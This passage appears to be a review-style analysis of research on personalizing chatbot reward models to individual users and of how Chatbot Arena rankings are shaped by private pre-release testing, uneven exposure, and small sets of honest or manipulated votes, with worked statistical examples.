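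It would also help to test whether a personal ranking predicts a user's later votes better than the overall ranking does, since that is what someone choosing a chatbot most wants to know. Researchers could compute the personal ranking from a user's first 40 votes and test both rankings on the next 20. *Personalized Benchmarking* doesn't report such a test. With so few votes, the overall ranking could easily predict better even for a user with distinct tastes, because it is far less noisy.

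An experiment with recruited people comes closer to that test. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited participants in the PRISM study back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each talked with four chatbots side by side without being told which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and one was given a written description of the participant. The other two were further trained on PRISM ratings, one on everybody's ratings pooled and one with an added component for each individual.

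People preferred both trained chatbots to the other two, but the individual version did only marginally better than the pooled one. The PRISM participants had rated about 46 answers each on average, so this is a realistic test of how much a chatbot can learn from a few dozen judgments. The small gain could mean that people want broadly similar things. It could also mean that 46 ratings are too few, that tastes changed in two years, or that this training method doesn't learn individual tastes well.

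## Predicting a person's preferences from few comparisons

A personal ranking takes hundreds of votes because it uses only one person's choices. Machine-learning researchers try to predict a person's preferences from a dozen votes by also using other people's choices. To test a model, they hide some of the person's votes and measure how often it predicts them correctly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

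A model that makes the same prediction for every voter can also do well on this test, because people agree about a lot. If one answer contains working code and the other doesn't, we can usually predict the vote without knowing the voter. We therefore have evidence of individual taste only if a personalized model predicts votes better than this shared model.

### A few shared dimensions of taste

Most of these methods assume that people differ along a few dimensions, such as how much they value detail or warmth. The model learns the dimensions from everybody's votes and then only has to find out where a new user lies on them. With B dimensions, the formula is

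reward of an answer for user u = w1 × R1 + w2 × R2 + … + wB × RB

where R1 to RB are the answer's scores on the shared dimensions and w1 to wB are the user's weights. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the chance that the user picks the first.

Suppose answer A scores 3 for detail and 1 for warmth, while answer B scores 1 for detail and 2 for warmth. A user who gives detail a weight of 0.8 and warmth a weight of 0.2 gets a reward of 2.6 from A and 1.2 from B, and picks A 80% of the time. A user with the opposite weights gets 1.4 from A and 1.8 from B, and picks A 40% of the time.

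With two dimensions and weights that sum to one, we have to estimate only one number per user, compared with 19 for a personal ranking of 20 chatbots, so a dozen votes might be enough. But the model can't represent a taste that lies outside its dimensions. The dimensions also have no names, and in some versions many different sets of them give identical predictions, so we shouldn't read them as personality traits.

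### Three ways to place a new user

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula directly. It starts with an existing reward model that turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers. It leaves that model unchanged and trains a simple layer on top to convert those numbers into B scores. Training adjusts this layer and the weights of all known users together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a new user, the layer stays fixed and only that user's weights change.

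*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) builds on a model by the psychologist Clyde Coombs in which every person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Such a model can represent someone who prefers a medium-length answer to a very short or very long one. *PAL* learns a few prototype ideal points and a space in which to measure distances, and describes each user as a weighted average of the prototypes. For a new user, it only has to learn the weights. Before that user has made any choices, it can use the average of all known users' weights.

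Variational preference learning, or VPL, doesn't fit any weights for a new user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together:

1. An encoder reads several of a user's choices and produces a bell curve of plausible values for a hidden vector, z, that describes the user.
2. A reward model receives an answer and a value of z drawn from that curve, and scores the answer for that user.
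3. Training rewards correct predictions and penalizes curves that stray far from a common starting curve.

A new user's choices go through the encoder once. The width of the curve indicates how uncertain the estimate of their preferences still is, so the system can ask the questions likely to reduce that uncertainty most. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many answers. But when Bose and colleagues tested VPL on chatbot answers and summaries, its accuracy improved little as new users supplied more examples.

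### PerSPL

All three methods learn only from labeled comparisons. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses single, unlabeled answers, which come without a user's name or vote. It predicts which of these answers each user would like and trains on the predictions.

PerSPL has to compare answers to different prompts, which ordinary training on votes doesn't allow. A reward model might score two answers to one prompt at 101 and 100, and two answers to another prompt at 1 and 0. It picks the right winner both times, but the losing answer to the first prompt scores far above the winning answer to the second. PerSPL adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each labeled pair toward zero. Both pairs would then score 0.5 and −0.5, making scores comparable across prompts.

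The rest of the method repeats a cycle:

1. Train a low-rank model like *LoRe*'s on the labeled comparisons, with the penalty.
2. For each user, estimate from these comparisons how likely an answer with a given score is to be one the user chose.
3. Apply this estimate to the unlabeled answers. In the Arena test, an answer counts as liked above 80% and as disliked below 20%, and the method ignores the rest.
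4. Train a new model on the real labels and the guesses together, giving the real ones more weight, then guess again.

Xu and colleagues tested the penalty on two of their four datasets, HelpSteer2 and Reddit TLDR. Adding the unlabeled answers lowered accuracy for known users by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points without the penalty, but raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty.

The table shows the main results. "Existing model" means the reward model that supplies the 4,096 numbers, with no further training. "Shared model" means the same model with an added layer trained on everyone's pooled labels.

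| Dataset | Known / new users | Labeled pairs per known / new user | Existing model | Shared model | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 100 / 100 simulated | 45 / 9 | 82.0% | 88.9% | 95.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 50 / 50 simulated | 50 / 10 | 67.2% | 63.1% | 71.4% |
| Reddit TLDR | 20 / 20 real | 100 / 50 | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.4% |
| Arena | 19 / 19 real | 25 / 12 | 78.6% | 79.2% | 82.0% |

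On HelpSteer2 and Reddit TLDR, the shared model did worse than the existing model it was built on, so it is a weak baseline there. Part of PerSPL's lead on those datasets may come from better training rather than from personalization.

### The Arena test

The Arena data come from the 33k release. Xu and colleagues started with its active users, dropped ties, set aside the last fifth of each user's votes for testing, and kept the 38 people who still had at least 25 votes for training. In each of five runs, they randomly chose 19 people to treat as known users and treated the other 19 as new. PerSPL correctly predicted 83.0% of known users' test votes, compared with 80.3% for the shared model, and 81.0% of new users' test votes, compared with 78.1%.

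The test contains 571 votes, or about 15 per user. One vote therefore changes a user's measured accuracy by nearly 7 points. At a true accuracy of 82%, the margin of error for one user is

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 15) ≈ 0.19

or 19 points either way. The least active of the 38 had only about six test votes, which gives a margin of about 30 points. We can't tell from these data which users PerSPL helped. Its average lead of 2.8 points over the shared model amounts to less than half a vote per user, or about 16 votes in total.

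Those 16 votes could still be convincing if the two models rarely disagreed, because only votes they predict differently affect the lead. In a single run, a lead of 16 is larger than chance would usually produce if the models differed on fewer than about 67 votes, or 12% of the test. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the predictions differed. They give a 95% interval of 0.8 to 3.2 points for the lead over *LoRe*, the next-best method. That interval reflects only variation between the five runs, which all used the same 38 people and 571 votes, so it doesn't measure how the result would change with other people.

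Even if PerSPL's lead over the shared model is real, it may not come from personalization. *LoRe* has the same kind of user weights as PerSPL but doesn't use unlabeled answers, and it scored 79.8%, only 0.6 points above the shared model. PerSPL, which adds the penalty and the unlabeled answers, scored 2.2 points higher than *LoRe*. The unlabeled answers might have helped the shared model too, but the study didn't test this.

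Xu and colleagues also compared PerSPL with its strongest rival on HelpSteer2 while randomly flipping a growing share of the labels. When they flipped half, the labels no longer carried any information about anyone's taste, yet PerSPL still led by 6.7 points. A lead that size can evidently arise for reasons other than better knowledge of the users.

### PRISM and other data with many choices per person

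PRISM seems well suited to these methods because each participant rated several answers. *LoRe*, by Bose and colleagues, used an average of fewer than four training examples per person and correctly predicted 71.0% of choices in PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a shared model.

That result has not held up. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in the code released with *LoRe*. The code stored the preferred answer as plain text but the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. They measured accuracy of about 98% with the error and about 59% after correcting it, no better than the existing reward model. The *LoRe* researchers told them that the error had affected the published figures.

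Eldagla and colleagues then measured the value of personalization more directly. Their version of the formula splits each user's weights into two parts:

weights of user u = weights shared by everyone + deviation of user u

After fitting both parts, they set every deviation to zero and measured how much accuracy the model lost. This is a fairer test than comparing two separately trained models because everything else stays the same. They used 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, and accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Limiting the analysis to the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons made no difference. On PRISM, a model fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a model fitted to someone else.

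The lack of a gain is especially surprising on Community Alignment, with its deliberately varied answers.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested personalization on data where gains should be easiest to find. They kept 131 Arena users and 723 PRISM participants, and only prompts that a language model classified as suitable for personalization. They also dropped pairs on which five AI judges largely agreed. Their method has a language model generate possible reasons for each of a person's choices, keep the reasons that help predict the person's other choices, and write a short description of the person.

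With Llama 3.3 70B, these descriptions matched PRISM participants' stated chatbot preferences 56% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for descriptions of randomly chosen other participants. The descriptions contain some information about people, but adding them to a shared reward model hardly changed its predictions. The table's Community Alignment figures are from Eldagla and colleagues and cover 60 new users.

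| Data | Shared model | With personal information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, Llama 70B | 71.5% | 72.2% | +0.7 |
| PRISM, Llama 70B | 63.5% | 64.0% | +0.5 |
| PRISM, Llama 8B | 64.3% | 63.1% | −1.2 |
| Community Alignment, 5 choices per new user | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 |
| Community Alignment, 50 choices per new user | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 |

The margins of error are about 5 points on Arena and 1.7 on PRISM, so none of the differences in the first three rows is clear. In the same study, the shared model also beat VPL, *PAL* and another personalized method by 3 points or more on PRISM and by 8 or more on Arena. The shared model had an advantage in that comparison because it trained on the full datasets instead of the filtered ones. Still, a company with thousands of votes would probably gain more from a good shared model than from any of these three methods.

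The gain from personalization on real chatbot data is therefore small so far, at most about 3 points. The gain in PRISM-X was similarly small.

Inconsistent choices limit how accurate any method can be. If people who repeat a comparison pick the same answer only 68% of the time, as in the experiment described earlier, even a perfect model of each person's tastes could predict at most about 80% of their choices. If PRISM participants were similarly consistent, a shared model with 64% accuracy would leave room for improvement, though some of that improvement might come from a better shared model.

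### Simulated users

The largest gains come from simulated users, whose preferences the researchers defined. In PersonalLLM, each simulated user's preferences are a randomly weighted mix of ten existing reward models. LoRe and PerSPL fit this same formula, so the data are certain to have the structure these methods assume. The simulated users' preferences also never change, and they never choose carelessly.

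The gain depends on how different the researchers make the simulated users. In tests by Bose and colleagues, *LoRe* beat a shared model by 7.4 points when most users followed a single reward model, but by 2.8 points when their weights were more even. The researchers didn't choose these settings to match real people, so we can't infer from the gains how much real people differ.

Poddar and colleagues simulated two users, one who always chose the more helpful answer and one who always chose the more honest answer, and removed the pairs on which the two users agreed. A shared model can't do better than chance on the remaining pairs, and it scored 50%, while VPL scored 75%. Real voters agree on many pairs. If only 10% of pairs divided people, the same 25-point improvement on those pairs would raise overall accuracy by 2.5 points.

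Simulations are more useful for checking whether a method would detect individual tastes if they existed. Eldagla and colleagues took the PRISM data, with 15 comparisons per person, and gave two groups of participants artificial, opposite tastes. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the lack of a gain on the original data doesn't simply mean that 15 comparisons are too few. But opposite tastes are the easiest to detect, and the method could still miss a mild preference for short answers or a taste that its 4,096 numbers don't capture. In a separate simulation with more varied personas, it matched about half of them to the wrong persona.

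A simulation can also show how uncertain an estimate is after a few choices. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a range for each of a user's weights. For simulated users who followed the method's own assumptions, the 90% ranges contained the true weight about 89% of the time after 10 or 25 comparisons. The paper's evidence from real people is a small proof of concept.

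### What people ask and what they prefer

When people write their own prompts, a preference model may learn what they ask about instead of what they like. Suppose everyone prefers the shorter answer 70% of the time when asking for code and 30% of the time when asking for a story. Ann asks for code in 90% of her prompts and stories in the rest, while Ben does the reverse. Ann then picks the shorter answer 66% of the time and Ben 34%, although their tastes are identical.

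| Model | Accuracy for Ann and Ben |
|---|---|
| Shared, looks only at length | 50% |
| Personalized, looks only at length | 66% |
| Shared, looks at length and type of prompt | 70% |

The personalized model seems to have learned that Ann likes brevity, but if she asked for a story, it would usually pick the wrong answer for her. The shared model that takes the prompt into account does better for both users without using their identities.

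The Arena test of PerSPL has this problem because the same people wrote the training and test prompts. The 38 users come from the 115 active users studied by Gârbacea and colleagues, whose topics varied widely. The shared model that PerSPL is compared with does read the prompts, but only through one simple layer, so it may miss much of what distinguishes a good answer to a coding prompt from a good story. Questions that a user repeats in both the training and test data add to the problem. On PRISM, the same confound should make personalization look better than it is, so the lack of a gain there is harder to dismiss.

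A better design gives everyone the same prompts and answers. Eldagla and colleagues did this in a simulation with 60 prompts, 20 answers to each, and 60 personas who judged answers from the same pool. Two personas who judged the same pair disagreed 37% of the time. A single model shared by all personas predicted the preferred answer correctly 52% of the time, while a separate model for each persona did so 91% of the time.

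Personas should be shown the same answers as well as the same prompts. If researchers wrote a special answer for every persona, a shared model could learn to recognize such answers and predict every vote without distinguishing between the personas. The test should also use prompts that are entirely absent from the training data. If some comparisons of a prompt's answers are in the training data and others are in the test, a model can memorize which answer tends to win. PRISM needs similar care, because one set of four rated answers produces six pairs. A model trained on pairs in which A beats B and B beats C can easily predict that A beats C.

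Reddit TLDR avoids part of the confound because the workers judged summaries of other people's posts. PerSPL's lead there can't come from what the workers chose to ask, so it is better evidence of individual differences than the Arena result, despite the weak baseline. But the workers were annotators rather than users with their own questions, and they may differ mainly in how they apply the instructions.

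Researchers could also separate topic from taste in the data they already have. If a model given only each user's past prompts predicted new votes as well as a model that also had their past votes, those past votes would have added nothing about taste. Researchers could also predict one user's choices with the weights fitted to another user who asks similar questions. If the first user has distinct tastes, their own weights should predict better.

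A short survey with fixed questions would avoid the problem for new chatbot users. VPL's language tests imitate such a survey, in which each user answers two to eight questions from a known set. However, the instructions would have to let users answer according to their own taste. Chen and colleagues warn that strict rating rules can erase the differences between people by making everyone apply the same standard.

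## How private testing and small sets of votes move the ranking

The prediction studies take Arena's votes as given, but a model's published rank also depends on how many versions its developer tested on the site first, how often the site showed the model, and sometimes a few unusual votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, investigates private testing and uneven exposure. Arena disputes many of the paper's conclusions, and simple arithmetic can resolve part of the dispute.

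### Private versions before a release

In pre-release testing, a developer runs unreleased models on Arena under code names, sees their scores privately and decides which model to publish. To count these models, Singh and colleagues wrote a script that entered about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025, 5,864 in all, and asked the models in each battle who had made them. Arena discards such conversations, so the script should not have affected the ranking.

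The script found 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from academic labs. Another 16 Meta models were on Arena's separate ranking for models that read images. Meta's count was probably higher than usual because these months led up to the release of Llama 4. The counts also depend on the models' own answers about who made them, which are sometimes wrong. One of the 27, code-named kronus, identified Meta as its maker 73 times, while another did so only once. Another 14 models never gave a usable answer.

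The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had entered its own models on Arena. They began the study after one of those models, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in too few battles. Cohere competes with the companies the paper describes as favored, and Arena sells evaluations to model developers, so both have an interest in the outcome.

Arena replied that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that large companies test more because they build more. It also counted nine pre-release tests for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues list six private Cohere models and explain that they submitted the four on the main ranking for their own experiments.

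The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Arena had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. In its reply, however, it promised that a future version of the rules would state explicitly that every developer may test several versions of a model. A small lab that read the earlier rules could easily have missed this option.

### What the best of many identical entries gains

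A score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, so a developer who publishes the highest of several scores will tend to publish a lucky one. Singh and colleagues prove this by noting that if F(x) is the chance that one version scores below x, the chance that N equally good versions all do so is F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) whenever F(x) is between 0 and 1, so the highest score tends to be above a typical one.

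The size of the excess depends on the standard error of the scores:

expected excess = standard error × m

Here m is the expected highest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. If the standard error is 5 points, the best of 50 identical versions should score about 11 points too high (5 × 2.25).

A standard error of 5 points is realistic for 3,000 votes. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is 347/√3,000, or 6.3 points, and counting ties as half wins reduces it to about 5. Arena's simulation, which started from real votes, also gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. But Arena can now list a model after 1,000 votes, when the standard error is about 9 points.

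| Identical versions tested | Expected excess with about 3,000 votes each | Expected excess with about 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 8 | 14 |
| 27 | 10 | 18 |
| 50 | 11 | 20 |

An 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of battles, an edge a user would hardly notice. A lead that small could still decide which model ranks first, since the top two models in November 2026 were 7 points apart.

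The excess shrinks as new votes arrive. Suppose a model enters the ranking with 3,000 votes and an 11-point excess. If the old votes stay in the calculation, about 7 points of the excess remain after 2,000 new votes and about 1 point after 27,000. If Arena drops the old votes, the expected excess disappears at once, but the score is less precise until enough new votes arrive.

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation. Their summary gives about 100 points for testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points for testing twenty. These figures are inconsistent, because testing more versions should increase the gain. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the original simulation, Arena objects that the researchers drew the scores from a bell curve and that their choice of its width determined the result. In the latest version of the paper, the researchers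 simulate battles and fit Bradley–Terry scores to them, but they still had to choose how much the tested versions differ.

Picking the best of twenty versions gains 50 points only if the versions' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and gaining 100 points from ten versions requires about 65. For chance alone to produce even the 27-point spread, each version would need to have fewer than 200 votes, far below Arena's minimum. Gains this large therefore require real differences in how much voters like the versions.

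### Two tests on the live site

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Arena itself in March 2025 by submitting two copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped and that the paper had left them out. The paper's latest version includes them, at about 21 points either way for each copy. With margins that wide, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time, so the result is not a sign of a fault in the scores. It does show that a developer who could publish the higher score and hide the lower one would gain several places by luck.

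The second test used two different versions of Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Equally good versions would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one of them. However, Singh and colleagues say these were the highest and lowest scores they obtained, and choosing the extremes makes a large gap more likely by chance.

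### Whether choosing the best version is a distortion

The more the versions differ, the smaller the role of luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 26 points, and measures each with a standard error of 5. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(26² + 5²), or about 26.5, and the best should be about 49 points above the average. Luck accounts for 5²/26.5² of that gain, or less than 2 points. The other 47 or so would remain if the same crowd cast fresh votes.

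Arena considers this kind of gain "not a problem", because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. If voters prefer version 14 and the developer releases it, the score correctly describes how much voters like the released model.

Singh and colleagues object that developers had unequal opportunities for private testing. In another of their simulations, a developer whose models are weaker on average than a rival's can still rank higher by testing several and publishing the best, while the rival submits only one. Willison considered this practice a classic example of gaming a leaderboard. The ranking may order the two published models correctly and still mislead someone who uses it to judge which company generally builds better models.

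The other objection is that the version Arena's voters like most may not be better anywhere else. Suppose differences between versions' scores on Arena have a correlation of 0.3 with differences in their scores on a company's own tasks, and the scores vary equally on both. A real gain of 47 points on Arena would then mean an expected gain of 14 points on those tasks. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected gain would be 42 points. Neither side measured this correlation. Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick ranked 30 places apart, which shows how far tuning for voters can move a model.

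Arena is therefore right that luck adds little to a model's score once it has thousands of votes, but selection can still change which qualities raise a model's rank, as Singh and colleagues argue. This matters less to someone choosing a chatbot for casual conversation than to a hospital choosing one to summarize patient records.

### Display rates and retired models

Arena's display rates peaked at 34% of a day's battles for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, and 17.9% for Meta. These peaks overstate the usual differences. Singh and colleagues estimate that, over the longer period from January 2024, OpenAI received 20.4% of all battle data and Google 19.2%.

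In its reply, Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the paper of reporting only 8.8%. The two figures cover different sets of models. The latest version of the paper gives 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models and 29.7% for 83 open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, whose parameters anyone can download. These add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

More battles make a model's score more precise, but they don't change its expected score if the voters and prompts stay the same. The larger advantage may be the data, because a company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it. When Cohere ran three private versions instead of one, the number of prompts it collected more than tripled.

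Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles. Retirement affected 88% to 89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones. Quality may explain part of the difference, because Arena's rules allowed it to retire models with better and cheaper rivals, and proprietary models tended to score higher.

Retiring models can make a ranking less accurate if too few pairs of models have been compared directly. In a simulation with seven models of known strength and 2,000 battles, Singh and colleagues recovered the correct order when every model could meet every other. When each model met only a few others, the four weakest came out in the wrong order. They don't show that Arena's record has such large gaps.

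In a more drastic test on real votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the 55k release, along with all its battles, which made up 6.2% of the data. Twenty-eight of the other models changed rank, one by ten places, but the reported change in rank correlation means that only about 29 of the 1,953 pairs of remaining models swapped order. The test also differs from ordinary retirement, which keeps a model's past votes and stops new ones.

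### Training on Arena's prompts

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to find out how much the extra data could help. The copies differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles. The researchers compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

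| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. With 500 prompts, a rise of 26 percentage points is far too large to be explained by which prompts happened to be chosen. Arena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live site. ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that may not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data.

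The flat MMLU scores don't establish Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the training helped only with Arena's kind of prompt. A model trained on conversations learns to write helpful answers, a skill that a multiple-choice test hardly measures. The model might also have improved on open-ended questions from people who had never visited Arena. Human ratings of its answers to such questions would be a better test.

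### The rules in 2026

Arena promised in 2025 to mark a model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. According to its changelog, Arena introduced the label on 18 September 2025 under the name "preliminary". It covers more models than Arena had promised, because one anonymous test before release triggers it. But the policy for removing the label requires "enough fresh votes" without giving a number, and it doesn't specify whether the old votes stay in the score.

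Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes only some of the changes Singh and colleagues asked for.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private versions | Arena shares them privately with the developer |
| Set a public limit, such as three versions at a time | Several versions allowed, limited only by the site's capacity |
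| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No equal shares; reasons include availability, newer versions and better, cheaper rivals |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for ranking integrity and user experience |
| List all retired models | Public list |

A developer can therefore still test many versions and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues also recommended publishing the number of versions tested, which would let readers estimate the effect of luck without revealing anything about the unreleased models.

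Other rules have become stricter. A developer that wants a score before its model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. Arena's April 2026 rules let developers choose a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions, for their public models. The October version omits this permission.

However, outsiders may find the ranking harder to check than Arena once promised. In an earlier version of its policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the company committed to sharing all the votes behind the public ranking from 1 July 2025, with model names, so that anyone could reproduce it. In the October 2026 policy, it commits to sharing only a portion of the data.

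### How few votes decide first place

Even without private tests, first place can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every possible set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores. The recalculation confirms the changes they report, but removing an even smaller set might also change the leader.

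In the 55k release, removing two of the 57,477 votes moved the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo into first place, ahead of the January 2024 version. In those two votes, the November version had lost to much weaker models, Vicuna 13B and StripedHyena Nous 7B. Removing a separate set of three votes swapped the fifth and sixth models.

Two votes can matter this much only if the leaders are almost tied. The average model in this release had about 1,800 battles, and the November version had more than any other model. Removing one surprising loss from 1,800 battles raises a score by roughly half a point, so the two leaders were probably less than a point apart. A one-point lead means an expected win rate of 50.1%, and the usual margins of error would already show that the order is unreliable.

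The result is more worrying when the margins of error show a clear leader. In some rankings where Arena's interval method put one model alone in first place, Huang and colleagues found that the model lost that position when they removed a small share of the votes.

Rankings based on expert votes were much harder to overturn. MT-Bench, a test from 2023, has 80 carefully written two-part questions, and its expert judges compared answers from six models. Putting Claude v1 ahead of GPT-4 required removing 92 of their 3,355 votes. The table also gives Oyarhoseini and colleagues' count of how many votes would have to be reversed to change first place.

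| Data | Judge | Votes | Removed to change first place | Share removed | Reversed to change first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 55k release | Public | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 3 |
| Arena, AI-judged set | AI model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 6 |
| Arena, questions about images | Public | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 25 |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 46 |
| MT-Bench | AI model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% | not tested |
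| NBA basketball games | None | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% | 15 |

The table doesn't show whether expert judges and better questions make MT-Bench more stable, as Huang and colleagues suggest. Basketball rankings involve no voters, yet dropping 17 of 109,892 game results changes which team ranks first. AI judges also gave a fairly stable ranking on MT-Bench and a fragile one on Arena. The gap between the top two competitors could explain much of this pattern, since GPT-4 was well ahead of the other models on MT-Bench. Isolating the effect of expertise would require experts and ordinary voters to judge the same answers from the same models.

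Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the analysis in May 2026. They needed to remove five votes from the 55k release to change first place, while Huang and colleagues needed to remove only two. Both teams used approximate methods to choose the votes, and these can miss the smallest set that would work. The teams may also have treated ties differently. Changing the leader by adding votes instead took nine.

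A stricter test required the lower-ranked model to overtake the one above it by enough that their margins of error no longer overlapped. Meeting this standard meant removing 13 times as many votes on average. For the 22nd and 23rd models in the 55k release, for example, it meant removing 19 votes instead of 2. For the second and third models on MT-Bench, it meant removing 62.

These are all worst cases, and changing votes at random hardly affected the ranking. Even when Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed the 30 votes they expected to do the most damage to the 55k ranking as a whole, only about 15 of its 2,016 pairs of models changed order. On their combined measure of stability, which also covers the full order and the margins of error, MT-Bench scored 0.662 and the 55k release 0.656. The large advantage of expert votes therefore applies only to first place.

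To make rankings more stable, Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, choosing prompts that better distinguish models, and checking the quality of votes. These steps could reduce noise, but they can't produce a reliable order for two models that people like equally well. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that a site could delay an update or collect more votes when a few votes would change the result. Reporting a tie for first place would also be honest.

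### Deliberate manipulation

Someone trying to promote a model would choose votes for their effect, so the worst case matters more here. Huang and colleagues report that *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a few hundred dishonest votes could significantly change the top of a ranking based on 1.7 million votes. In a comparison across several datasets, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed about 74 votes on average to move a model into or out of a chosen top group. The models they chose were already next to the group's boundary, so this average applies only to small changes in rank.

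Dishonest votes move a new model's score the most because it has few votes. If a model has 3,000 honest votes and wins half of them, 100 dishonest votes in its favor raise its score by 11 points, as much as testing 50 identical versions and choosing the one with the best score. If it has 50,000 honest votes, the same 100 votes add less than one point.

Careless voting can also change models' ranks. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Defenses designed to detect coordinated voting may miss this, because careless voters don't all favor the same model.

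One proposed defense discards votes that contradict a confident prediction of the winner. In the rigging study, this reduced the effect of manipulation, but the most effective method still raised its target model by more than six places. The filter also discards honest votes. Suppose a model wins 75% of its battles against a weaker one. If the filter discards every vote for the underdog when the favorite's predicted chance of winning exceeds 70%, the favorite will appear to win every time.

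Other defenses limit how much any one person can vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes defenses that its researchers developed with Arena's team after disclosing their work to Arena in August 2024. These include user logins, limits on the number of votes and detection of suspicious patterns. The researchers ran all their tests in simulation, not on the real ranking. By 2025 Arena was already using bot detection and limits for each network address. Limits per address also restrict honest people who share a connection, and logins may discourage casual visitors from voting.

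In January 2026 Arena started applying its vote filters more consistently. The rankings barely changed, although Arena warned that scores based on few votes could move more. This is mildly reassuring about the votes that the filters catch, but it can't show how many dishonest votes get past them.

The manipulation studies show what an attacker could do, but they provide no evidence that a company has done it. Singh and colleagues couldn't investigate this because Arena removes suspicious votes before it releases data. They do point out that Arena tells developers when a pre-release test begins and which code name their model has, so employees could know which anonymous model to vote for. An outside auditor with access to the unfiltered votes could check whether employees vote for their own company's model.
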